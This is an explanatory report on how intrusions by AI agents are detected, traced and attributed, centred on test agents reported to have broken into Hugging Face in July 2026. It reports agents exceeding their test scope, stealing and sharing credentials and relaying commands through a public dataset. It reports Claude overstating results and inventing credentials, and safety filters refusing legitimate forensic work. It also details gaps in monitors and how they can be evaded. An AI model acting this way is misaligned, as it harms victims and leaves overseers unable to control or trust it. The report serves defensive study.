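Knowing that an intruder is an agent helps defenders decide how urgently and how widely to respond. Criminals' average breakout time was already below half an hour in 2025, and an agent also works through nights and weekends. A weekend alert that shows signs of an agent should therefore page someone that day, even if it would otherwise wait until Monday. Responders should also expect the agent to have several ways in. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes how the intruder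 changed routes and rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path. Against such an intruder, finding all the affected credentials and revoking them together is safer than blocking them one at a time.

Recognizing an agent can also slow the response if staff assume it is one of their own. A company whose employees use coding agents will see plenty of fast, repetitive activity that matches the signs in the table above. Elastic therefore advises companies not to trust everything an approved agent starts, and to keep alerts on for outcomes such as a program collecting credentials.

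### Language models in triage and investigation

Hugging Face used language models twice during the July intrusion. The first time, a model helped expose the attack during triage by separating security signals from the daily noise.

Such a model is another filter with its own error rates. If it dismissed 99 percent of the 1,000 false alerts in the example above and kept 95 percent of the 20 real ones, staff would receive about 29 alerts a day, of which 19 would be real. The model would dismiss one real alert, which would matter if it were the only trace of an intrusion. Hugging Face has not published error rates for its model, and one success doesn't show how many real signals it dismisses.

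The second use was working out what the agents had done. The record contained 17,613 actions, which investigators grouped into about 6,280 clusters. At one minute per action, one person would need more than seven 40-hour weeks to read it. Hugging Face had analysis agents go through the log, build a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

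Nobody tested that comparison, but the dates make it plausible. The last logged action was on 13 July, and by 16 July Hugging Face could describe the main stages of the attack. The detailed timeline followed 11 days later. The initial analysis also depended on the agent's own logs from the outside sandbox. Victims seldom get such logs, and a model can't reconstruct actions that left no record. A faster investigation doesn't make the first alert come earlier, but it can speed up containment by showing which credentials need replacing.

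Safety filters delayed the start of the investigation. Hugging Face first tried leading models hosted by their developers, but the providers' filters rejected the material because it contained real attack commands and malicious code, and they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the refusals delayed the investigation.

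A company can avoid this delay by testing any model meant for investigations on real malicious material beforehand and keeping one that runs locally as a fallback, as SANS Internet Storm Center recommends. The fallback depends on such models remaining available. Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* in July 2026 that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

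## Detection by the agent's developer or model provider

The company running the model can often read an agent's purpose in its reasoning, while a victim has to infer it from logins and database reads. OpenAI published a line from one agent's reasoning during the Hugging Face intrusion: "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

Knowing an agent's task helps detection as much as knowing its reasoning. In the invented freight case, the research firm had told its agent to compile prices, so using someone else's password was plainly unauthorized. The freight company didn't know the task and saw only an employee's account reading a database. A provider can also compare an agent's tool calls with the customer's history and notice, for example, that an account previously used to write marketing copy is now being used to scan networks.

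The developer or model provider can also notice a problem earlier than the victim, whose own monitoring can't detect the agent until it contacts the victim's systems. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet more than three days before they obtained any data from Hugging Face's servers, and an alert in that time could have prevented the intrusion.

A developer testing its own model can stop the run, and a provider can close a customer's account. But a provider knows less about a customer's run than a developer knows about its own test, because the program that carries out the tool calls usually runs on the customer's machines, and the customer may have lied about the task.

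### Monitoring at OpenAI since July 2026

Before the intrusion, OpenAI was using AI to check its models' written reasoning, a practice called chain-of-thought monitoring. The monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a wider requirement. OpenAI must now monitor all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, a newer and more capable model, it must monitor all tool use. The rule does not cover weaker models, although Anthropic's agents needed only basic techniques to break into real companies. OpenAI says it eventually wants to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

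People can't realistically monitor this much activity without using more AI, according to a researcher's analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion cited in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response. Small detectors called activation probes check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to a language model for review. An investigative agent and then a further automated investigation handle the cases that remain. Only a few cases reach the layers that need more computing, but OpenAI still estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

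OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitors flag concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on ending evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

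Together, the new targets allow about an hour between a monitor's first flag and a pause. On 19 July, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. Under the targets, they would have paused the runs by 13:03 UTC, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. But the targets don't limit how long an agent can work before the first flag, so one that went unnoticed for two days could still meet them.

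The pause rule may matter more than the 30-minute targets. When an alert in June led staff to an ExploitGym run, they advised that there was no need to stop it. The new rule reverses the default, so staff now need a reason to let a run continue. The rule could still fail in a test of hacking ability, because responders expect to see hacking there.

### OpenAI's claim about the July breach

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the agents' early activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before they breached Hugging Face. If the breach began at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the page would have gone out by the evening of Thursday 9 July in San Francisco. Pausing the agents within the next half hour would have stopped them about four and a half hours before one of them shared the 14 Hugging Face user credentials.

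The claim is plausible because hundreds of agents wrote openly about what they were doing, which would have given the monitors many chances to catch one. OpenAI could have made a stronger claim, since a page when the agents regained internet access would have come more than three days before the breach. Either OpenAI is being cautious, or the monitors would not have flagged the first steps.

However, this is a retrospective test on a case whose outcome OpenAI already knew. For its review of past runs, the company used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at recognizing the kinds of behavior in the incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, a good result on the same incident is weak evidence of how it would handle a different one.

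The test also doesn't measure false alarms. A monitor that paged staff about every run would have caught the July agents too, and earlier. OpenAI's technical report gives no false-alarm rate, but Anthropic's search of its own evaluations, which found three intrusions in 141,006 runs, shows why one is needed. A monitor that wrongly paged staff about one run in a thousand would have produced about 141 false pages alongside the three real ones. At up to half an hour each, these would take three teams as much as 70 hours to dismiss, and staff might well start dismissing them too quickly after the first hundred.

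Testing the monitor on incidents its designers had not seen, and counting how often it pages staff in an ordinary week, would give better evidence than rerunning it on the July activity. OpenAI's October description lists checks that can provide such evidence: tests on simulated attacks and recorded incidents, audits of current internal traffic, and attempts by testers to defeat the system.

In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. These safeguards include instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary tests, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript, and the production setup could cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But roughly 700 agents took part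 in July, so a hundredfold cut would leave about seven, and a single agent found the 14 credentials and shared them with the rest. The safeguards would have made the intrusion much less likely, but the published tests don't show that they would have prevented it.

### How far developers can rely on monitoring

Monitoring can only find intrusions in the runs it covers. In a pilot exercise testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system, METR estimated that the system could cover only 75 to 94 percent of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). METR also found weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to avoid monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

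Roughly half of the text that passes through Anthropic's agent software reaches the main monitor, according to an analysis by ai.rud.is (2026) of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Software filters out false positives and sends about 50 transcripts a week to researchers for manual review. A single transcript can record more than 30 hours of an agent's work. A METR staff member who spent three weeks testing the system in February and March found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

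METR later reviewed the risk report's section on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to safeguards such as monitoring. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

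The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions. The review concerned catastrophic harm, a much higher bar than a break-in at one company. Still, the withheld examples are a reason not to treat a developer's silence as evidence that its agents haven't broken into anything.

Written reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring. Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026) study how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they control what the written reasoning contains, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Better pretraining and some changes in model design improve reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues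 call both measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. Axios reports that Astra already writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which OpenAI says was unintentional.

Tool calls remain visible even if the reasoning disappears, because an agent can't log in to a server without issuing the command. A monitor limited to tool calls faces some of the same ambiguity as the victim, since a login can look harmless, but it has the advantage of access to the agent's task.

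### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude, the best-known case of a provider catching a customer. The attackers, whom Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and, at its peak, carried out several operations per second.

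Anthropic investigated for ten days. During that time it closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It published its report in November, at least five weeks after the investigation ended.

Each task that the group gave Claude looked legitimate on its own, and the operators said they were doing defensive security testing. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. A provider that judges one request at a time could therefore miss such a campaign, but waiting for a pattern delays detection. Real security testers and investigators also send many of the same requests, and providers' filters mistakenly blocked Hugging Face when it sought help analyzing the July attack.

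The transcripts did not reliably show what had happened at the targets. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as credentials that did not work. An investigator who relied on Claude's reports would have counted too many break-ins. To confirm an intrusion, a provider also needs evidence from the victim's side.

Closing the accounts did not necessarily end the intrusions. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, which could continue without Claude. Each victim still had to identify and revoke its stolen credentials.

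Outside security researchers criticized the report for omitting indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file hashes. Indicators might have had limited value because the group mostly used common open-source tools, but addresses could still have helped other targets search old records. The report also omits the victims' names and the date the campaign began. Without that date, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the victims' dwell times or how long the group used Claude before the company noticed. Anthropic may have had good reason to keep the victims' names private, but a start date would have revealed much less about them.

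### Provider reports in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, the largely automated methods used in the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, from state services to individuals.

In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used AI at every stage of its operations against more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic includes indicators of compromise this time, and Microsoft provides some outside support, having already published a report in July on a method the group used against hotel guests. But Anthropic does not say when it detected the group, so the case doesn't show how quickly a provider notices an intrusion.

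In a second case, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. An agent running on a stolen key looks to the provider like a legitimate customer. The account records lead to the customer whose key was stolen, who may be able to say when the key leaked but not who took it.

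Three weeks is long compared with the attacks. One break-in in the same operation went from a stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that takes weeks to recognize misuse will be too late to protect the first victims, but it can still protect later ones by closing the account, which no victim can do.

Anthropic has also analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, roughly 70 a month. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Detection is therefore routine, but the count doesn't measure what share of misuse the company catches or how long each account was active before the ban.

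### What providers can't see

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot read the transcripts or close an account. Detection then depends entirely on the victim and any intermediaries, however good monitoring becomes at OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Where the model runs | Who can read the transcript | Who can stop the agent from the source side |
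|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test | Developer | Developer |
| Provider's service, used by a customer | Customer, and provider within its privacy terms | Either |
| Open-weight model rented from a hosting service | Customer, and possibly the service | Either |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own machines | Operator | Operator |

This gap will probably grow. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as the July agents. Better monitoring by providers also gives criminals a reason to switch to models that nobody else monitors. If they do, providers could report fewer malicious accounts even as agent intrusions increase.

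A provider also sees only its own part of a campaign that uses models from several companies. One company might receive requests to map a network and another requests to sort the stolen files, and neither set would look like a complete break-in. In the hijacked server case described earlier, the attacker used both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and analysts could read both sets of logs because the server's owner had copied them. Providers could get a similar view by quickly sharing account details and indicators, but they would first have to recognize that their part was suspicious.

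Privacy terms limit how far back a provider can look. Under some business agreements, the provider stores little or none of the customer's text. An automated monitor can still check the text as it passes through, but nobody can reread it later. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in, and Anthropic found all four of its own, by rereading old transcripts. If a provider deletes transcripts after 30 days, a victim that discovers an espionage intrusion after 122 days, the median in Mandiant's 2025 cases, would ask for the records of the first access about three months after they were deleted.

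## Tracing an agent's actions from one organization to the next

A victim that finds an agent in its systems usually knows only the last address or account the agent used. Its investigators ask the provider of that address or account which customer was using it, a step called a hop. If the answer is another rented server or a stolen account, they repeat this step with the next organization until they reach the source organization.

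The freight company in the invented case had to trace only one hop, because the research firm rented the server that its agent connected through. Intruders who want to hide use more hops. An agent that isn't hiding can also create many hops, since it may use any outside service that helps with its task.

Investigators have to give a large service more than an IP address to identify a customer, because many customers share the same address and it may match thousands of accounts. According to Zero Hunt, the intruder that Sysdig observed in May 2026 sent its traffic through 11 addresses of Cloudflare Workers, which runs small programs for many customers. To find the right customer, Cloudflare would probably need the exact time of each connection and the server it reached. A mistake over the time zone could lead to the wrong customer.

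### What each kind of intermediary can answer

| Intermediary | What its records can show | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Who rented a server at a given minute, how they paid and where they logged in from | The customer may be another victim |
| Code sandbox, which runs programs that users submit | The submitted code, the time and the user's account | A sandbox without logins has only an address |
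| File-sharing or storage service | Which account uploaded a file and which addresses downloaded it | Intruders often use other people's accounts |
| VPN service, which sends customers' traffic out under its own address | Which subscriber used an address at a given time | Some services keep no such records |
| Owner of a stolen account | The account's login history, and perhaps how the password leaked | The owner doesn't know who used it |

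Any of these organizations may answer out of goodwill, especially if the intruder harmed them too. Many hosting companies will remove a hostile file or suspend an account when a victim complains, but won't name the customer without a legal order. In the United States, investigators can obtain a subscriber's name, payment details and connection times with a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant for the contents of an account. They can also require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek the order.

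A private company has none of these powers. It can report the intrusion to the police, or sue the unknown intruder and ask the court for a subpoena, which may take weeks. If the intermediary is abroad, the police usually need help from that country's authorities, which can take months. The owner of a stolen account is often easier to deal with, because they have a reason to help, can look up their own login history, and can allow the provider to release the account's contents.

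Hugging Face went to the FBI, as the law firm Lowenstein notes in *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, but direct contact with OpenAI is what linked the two companies' cases.

### The route of July 2026

OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the company's package server. From 9 July they ran commands inside an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. They stored files in a stolen account at Organization 1, a file host, and used leaked tokens to act as Hugging Face users.

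The application had no direct network path to Hugging Face's internal servers, according to the company's summary, which Schneier quotes. OpenAI says the agents got around this by placing commands in a public Hugging Face dataset that a program on the compromised servers checked every five seconds. Because the commands passed through its own platform, Hugging Face could look up the accounts involved without asking another organization.

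The table combines records that the companies have described with those that such services normally keep.

| Party | Records useful for tracing | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests through the package server, and the agents' transcripts | A complete account of what happened on other companies' machines |
| Modal | The identity of its customer | The identity of whoever submitted code to the customer's application |
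| Modal's customer | The submitted code and some of the agents' logs | Any user's name, because the application had no login |
| Organization 1 | The stored files and the account owner's name | The identity of whoever used the leaked password |
| Owners of leaked tokens | Activity under their own accounts | The identity of whoever found the token |
| Hugging Face | The uploaded datasets, the accounts used and the commands run on its servers | The origin of the traffic that reached Modal's customer |

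Tracing the agents from Hugging Face back through Modal could have required answers from four organizations. Modal could name its customer, but Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* explains that the customer's application compiled and ran code from anyone on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Akshat Bubna, Modal's technology chief, confirmed this. The customer could therefore have supplied little more than the address the code came from. If that address belonged to a company that rents servers to OpenAI, the company would have had to name OpenAI, which would then have had to search its own records. Some requests would have led to other services first, because the agents also sent traffic through a public web-testing service and a screenshot service.

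Hugging Face avoided much of this because it recovered some of the agents' logs from the application. A victim normally has to ask a server's owner for such logs, because entering the server without permission can be a crime.

Investigators who traced the activity to OpenAI would still have had to identify the agent responsible. Many of OpenAI's test runs had shared one credential for the package server until the company began removing it on 5 July, and on 9 July agents obtained anonymous access tokens. The server's logs could show that a request came from the test environment, but probably not which agent had made it. To identify the agent, investigators needed the agents' own records. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but even these lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

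### Following traffic through the network

Some technical methods try to follow an intruder without asking each organization in turn. One of them, IP traceback, traces packets (the small units in which data travels) that carry a forged sender address. Attackers can forge the address in a flooding attack, which overwhelms a site with traffic, because they need no replies. Savage, Wetherall and colleagues (2001) proposed in *Network Support for IP Traceback* that routers mark a random sample of the packets they forward. The victim can then work out the path from the marks without help from internet providers during the search.

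Suppose that every router marks one packet in 25, and that a later mark replaces an earlier one. The probability that a packet arrives with the mark of a router 15 steps away is

0.04 × 0.96^14 ≈ 0.023,

or about one packet in 44. A flood of many thousands of packets supplies plenty of marks, provided that the routers along the path take part.

Packet marking does little to trace agent intrusions. An agent that logs in or downloads files needs replies, so the sender address on its packets is genuine, but it belongs to a relay. The relay opens its own connection to the victim and sends new packets, so the marks on them lead back only to the relay, whose address the victim already has.

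To trace a connection past a relay, which researchers call a stepping stone, investigators must work out which incoming connection matches which outgoing one. Encryption usually hides the contents of both, so investigators can compare only packet sizes, counts and timings. *Non-blind watermarking of network flows* (2012) points out that these also change somewhat as traffic passes through the relay.

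Zhang and Paxson's *Detecting Stepping Stones* (2000) describes an early timing method that relies on the pauses in a person's typing. About a quarter of keystroke packets arrive at least half a second after the previous one. The program monitors a site's link to the internet and records each time a connection resumes after half a second of silence. If two connections repeatedly resume within 80 milliseconds of each other, and always in the same order, the program reports them as a pair.

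Zhang and Paxson compared the unencrypted contents of 3,831 connections in traffic from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and found 23 true pairs. The timing program found 21 of them and raised no false alarms. The two it missed lasted 15 and 34 seconds. In a larger sample from the University of California at Berkeley, it reported 74 pairs, all real, and missed five that comparing contents had found.

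But nearly all of these relays were legitimate. Berkeley had more than 100 a day, some of them from people who logged in to one university machine to reach another that did not accept outside connections. One user regularly logged in from Berkeley to a site in Asia and from there back to Berkeley. A relay is therefore weak evidence of an intrusion, even when the match is correct.

Newer methods replace the fixed timing rule with a neural network. *Tracing the Chain* (Mathews, Wright and Hopper, 2026) trained one to recognize connections belonging to the same chain and tested it on simulated chains, with traffic patterns based on recordings from a hacking contest. The table gives the share of pairs of connections from the same chain that the model found when comparing traffic at the edge of a computer network, at two false-alarm rates. SSH is the standard encrypted form of remote login. DNS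 normally translates website names into addresses, but intruders can also use it to carry hidden data.

| Connections in the chain | One false alarm per 1,000 unrelated pairs | One per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SSH | 99.2% | 71.0% |
| A mixture of types | 74.8% | 17.4% |
| DNS | 13.2% | 0.4% |

A change to the training raised the figures in the last column to 94.6 percent for SSH and 41.3 percent for mixed chains, but did not help with DNS.

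The stricter setting matters because real chains are as rare as other hostile events. Mathews and colleagues give the example of a network with a million pairs of connections an hour, ten of them from real chains. The stricter setting would cut false alarms there from about 1,000 an hour to ten.

Tracing is easier than this kind of monitoring because the investigator already knows which outgoing connection carried the attack. If 1,000 incoming connections were open at the time, there are only 1,000 pairs to check, and even the less strict setting would produce about one false match. Zhang and Paxson also suggested that an attacked site could contact the site the attack came from, which would then search its stored traffic for the incoming connection. This works only if the relay's owner has kept that traffic. At Berkeley, one day of remote-login traffic took up about a gigabyte.

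All these methods assume that traffic changes little as it passes through a relay. *Detecting Encrypted Interactive Stepping-Stone Connections* notes that some later studies formalize this assumption as a limit on how far an attacker can delay or alter the packets. *Tracing Intruders behind Stepping Stones* warns that timing changes at a relay can make related connections look different or unrelated ones look alike. It proposes a watermark, in which the defender adds small delays to one connection and looks for the same pattern in others. Mathews and colleagues found that even modest timing changes made their own method much less accurate.

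None of these experiments used traffic from AI agents. An agent pauses while its model produces the next step, so one that logs in through a relay might create bursts of traffic much like a person's. The July agents instead left commands in a dataset for a program to collect. If the program checks every five seconds and a command arrives at a random moment, the chance that it collects the command within 80 milliseconds is 0.08/5, or 1.6 percent. The agent uploads the command and the program downloads it later, so there is also no continuous connection to follow.

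Timing methods also require observing traffic on both sides of the relay. Hugging Face could watch its own border but not the connections entering the application on Modal. Tracing traffic through a web service that handles thousands of encrypted requests a second is even harder, because an outside observer can't tell which upload belongs to which download. The service can match them using its own records, so the investigator still has to ask the service for that information.

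### Following cause and effect inside one network

Within its own network, a company can connect events more directly, using a provenance graph. Monitoring software builds the graph by adding a link whenever a program reads or writes a file, starts another program or opens a network connection. An investigator can start with the stolen data and follow the links backward.

At Hugging Face, investigators could use such a graph to trace a download of private source code back to a stolen key for the company's VPN, then to the command that took the key, and then to the uploaded dataset that let the agents run commands. The platform's logs could add the account and address behind the upload. The approach also works across several machines if the company records all of them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of intrusion detection on individual computers, cites work from as early as 2005 on cause and effect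 across machines.

The main source of error is a program that runs for a long time and handles many unrelated files. Suppose a server processes 100 datasets in turn and writes one result for each. A simple graph records only which files the program had read before it wrote each result, so it links the first result to one dataset, the second to two and the last to all 100. Only 100 of the resulting 5,050 links are real. Starting a separate program for each dataset would remove the false links but would be somewhat slower.

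The graph ends where a program connects to another organization's machine, because that organization holds the records of what happened next. Two organizations could join their graphs, but both would need to have recorded enough detail, kept it and agreed to share it. If the connection goes to an encrypted file-sharing site, the victim's network records may show the site's name but not the file or the account, and many harmless programs will have contacted the same site that day.

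### How quickly the trail disappears

Since no technical method crosses every border, tracing time depends heavily on how long each organization takes to answer. Suppose the victim sends its first request *s* days after the event, each organization takes *h* days to answer, and all of them keep logs for *R* days. The *k*th organization receives its request on day

s + (k − 1)h

and can answer only if this is no later than day *R*.

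A search might begin 2.4 days after the event, about the time between the first data leaving Hugging Face's servers and the last logged action. If tracing the agent from one organization to the next takes three days, investigators would contact the first organization on day 2.4, the second on day 5.4 and the third on day 8.4. If each organization keeps logs for seven days, the third would already have deleted its records of the event.

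| Search begins after | Time per hop | Logs kept for | Organizations reached in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 days | 3 days | 7 days | 2 |
| 2.4 days | 1 day | 7 days | 5 |
| 2.4 days | 3 days | 30 days | 10 |
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days | 0 |
| 14 days | 3 days | 30 days | 6 |
| 14 days | 30 days | 90 days | 3 |
| 122 days | 3 days | 90 days | 0 |

Mandiant's median time to detection was 14 days across all its 2025 cases and 122 days for espionage. Late detection can make tracing impossible because the logs it depends on may already have been deleted. Keeping logs longer helps a great deal, but only if every organization on the route does so, since one that deletes its logs after a week can prevent investigators from tracing the agent any further.

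Investigators can save time by separating the request to preserve logs from the request to explain them. An organization that preserves the relevant logs on the first day can then take three days or three months to review them. It can also pass the request to the next organization as soon as it identifies that organization, before finishing its own review. If that takes half a day per hop, the third organization in the example receives the request on day 3.4 instead of day 8.4.

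A victim that already knows of several intermediaries can save time by sending requests to all of them at once. In its investigation, Hugging Face found both the application on Modal and the account at Organization 1, so it could have asked both companies to preserve their logs on the same day.

Some organizations will never answer, however much time they have. If each answers with probability *p*, independently of the others, a trace across *n* hops succeeds with probability p^n. A four-hop trace has a 41 percent chance of success when *p* is 80 percent, a 66 percent chance when *p* is 90 percent, and a 6 percent chance when *p* is 50 percent.

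A second or third route improves the odds. With three separate four-hop routes to the same source and an 80 percent chance at each hop, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.8^4)^3 ≈ 0.79.

Real routes often share an intermediary, which reduces the gain. Keeping logs longer raises *p* when deleted logs are the obstacle, but not when the intermediary refuses to help or never recorded who was using its service.

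### Shortcuts past the chain

Investigators can skip the intermediaries if the victim's evidence points directly to the source. Hugging Face and OpenAI did this when they compared credentials, a server name and a storage account. In the example above, one question to the right company has an 80 percent chance of success, about twice that of the four-hop chain, and takes three days instead of twelve.

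Investigators can also find an earlier, more direct route by tracing a reused credential. Hugging Face could search its logs for every use of a leaked token, including any before the intruder had a relay. In the separate activity in May, for example, agents used exposed tokens through OpenAI's own web cache, which fetched internet pages for them, so fewer intermediaries hid the traffic's origin.

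On 8 July, before the agents were using the application on Modal, they tried to fetch test material from Hugging Face through OpenAI's package server. If those requests arrived, an address used by OpenAI may have been in Hugging Face's ordinary web logs more than two days before the break-in. That would have been an even simpler clue, but investigators would have had to notice a few requests among the site's normal traffic, and the address might have been linked only to a cloud company's name.

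The agents' choice of target could have narrowed that search. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and CyberGym, a related test. Few organizations run such tests with large numbers of agents, and Hugging Face could have asked the most likely ones to search their records for the name "Hugging Face". A criminal might want the same files, so this clue would have justified asking only in private.

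A victim can also publish technical details of an intrusion so that many organizations can search for them at once. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July listed no addresses, account names or file hashes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's early disclosures did not name the other services its agents had used either. Publishing such details can warn an intruder who is still active and expose the innocent owner of a stolen account. A victim can reduce these risks by first sharing the details privately with cloud hosts and AI developers. A developer that doesn't know its agent is responsible could then match them to its own logs within hours. A criminal operator would not reply, so investigators would still need the intermediaries' records.

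## Naming the responsible party

Even after investigators trace an intrusion to a machine or a company, they may not know who is responsible. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin distinguishes between the machine an intrusion came from, the person who set it in motion, and the party ultimately responsible. He illustrates the distinction with an invented attack on a US defense computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from the home computer of Karen, an 84-year-old in Arkansas. George, a Chinese citizen in Greece, has taken control of Karen's computer. He belongs to a Russian crime group whose leader is a close friend of an officer in Russia's security service. The officer has recently complained to the leader about activity at the San Francisco site.

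With enough evidence, investigators can identify Karen's computer, the computer in Greece and George. They could still make a plausible case for holding any one of George, the crime group, Russia, China or Greece responsible. Choosing among them takes a legal or political judgment, because governments have not agreed on how much involvement makes a state responsible for an intrusion.

The Hugging Face intrusion does not fit this scheme neatly. The machines included OpenAI's package server and an application on Modal. Nobody was at the keyboard, and the OpenAI staff who started the evaluation did not choose Hugging Face as a target. The responsible party was easier to name than the person, which is the reverse of George's case. In 2016, Lin mentioned only in passing that the perpetrator could be a program that someone set to run autonomously.

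### Different purposes need different answers

*Untangling Attribution* (Clark and Landau, 2011) argues that the kind of attribution a victim needs depends on what it will be used for. To stop a flood of traffic from thousands of hijacked computers, a website's staff need only the addresses of enough of those computers. A mistake does little harm, since a wrongly blocked visitor loses access to one site for a few minutes. A senior FBI official told Clark and Landau that investigators, by contrast, are looking for a person rather than a computer. To punish the attacker, the police need a name and evidence that will hold up in court, but they don't need either during the attack.

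The same reasoning applies to agent intrusions.

| Purpose | What the victim or government must establish | Likely result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off access | The credential or address in use | A legitimate user loses access for a while |
| Stop the agent at its source | The source organization | An innocent company searches its logs |
| Prosecute | A person, and usually that person's intent | An innocent person faces trial |
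| Punish a state | The operator, and the state's link to the operator | A conflict with the wrong country |

A victim can take the steps near the top of the table on weak evidence while it gathers stronger evidence for the rest. Hugging Face cut off the agents a week before it knew whose they were.

### How analysts reach a judgment

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a judgment that analysts build up on three levels and hold with more or less confidence, rather than a problem they either solve or fail to solve. Analysts at the technical level use code, addresses and logs to study how the intruder got in. Those at the operational level combine this with other information to work out what kind of operation it was and what abilities it required. Senior officials at the strategic level ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from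 level to level, because a log can show how a program got in but not what its owner wanted.

A 2014 CrowdStrike investigation went through all these levels. A researcher found the handle "cpyy" in several coordinated break-ins and connected it to a real person through internet registration data. That person had carelessly posted pictures of military hats and a building in Shanghai in an online photo album, in a folder named "office". The researcher matched the building to the headquarters of a Chinese military unit, which connected the malicious code to an organization.

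Most evidence is less direct. In 2013, Mandiant linked a group it called APT1 to another Chinese military unit. The group's traffic came from Shanghai, its operators usually had their keyboards set to Chinese, and its victims were in industries that China considered strategic. Mandiant acknowledged one other possibility, that a secret organization of Chinese speakers had been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. The group had been active since 2006, so about seven years passed between its first intrusions and the public attribution.

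According to Rid and Buchanan, the quality of an attribution depends on the available time, the available resources and the attacker's skill. Governments with large intelligence agencies have an advantage because they can look beyond the victim's network. When intruders stole data from US defense and research bodies in the late 1990s, investigators checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for new communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government. Lin adds that early judgments are generally less believable than later ones, so a government that names a culprit quickly usually accepts a higher risk of error.

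### What agents change

When an agent carries out the intrusion, the developer, the operator, the account holder and the owner of a hijacked machine may be four different parties. In a case Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, criminals used a stolen AI key from an account that belonged to one of their victims. Investigators who trace the connections backward would first reach the owner of any hijacked machine and then the account holder, who are both victims. Recognizing the model may be easier, but it identifies only the developer.

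Agents also weaken the clues that analysts use to tell human groups apart. The human examples below come from Rid and Buchanan.

| Clue | Human example | Problem when an agent does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | Servers run by Chinese officers went quiet at lunch, overnight and on weekends, Shanghai time | An agent can work around the clock |
| Language | The spying program Careto contained Spanish slang | A model can write in many languages |
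| Reused code | The spying program Duqu shared key parts with Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges | One model may write similar code for unrelated operators |
| Skill | Few governments could have built and tested Stuxnet | The operator may have little skill |
| Mistakes | A leader of the hacking group Anonymous once forgot to hide his address | An agent's mistakes may reveal its task but not its operator |
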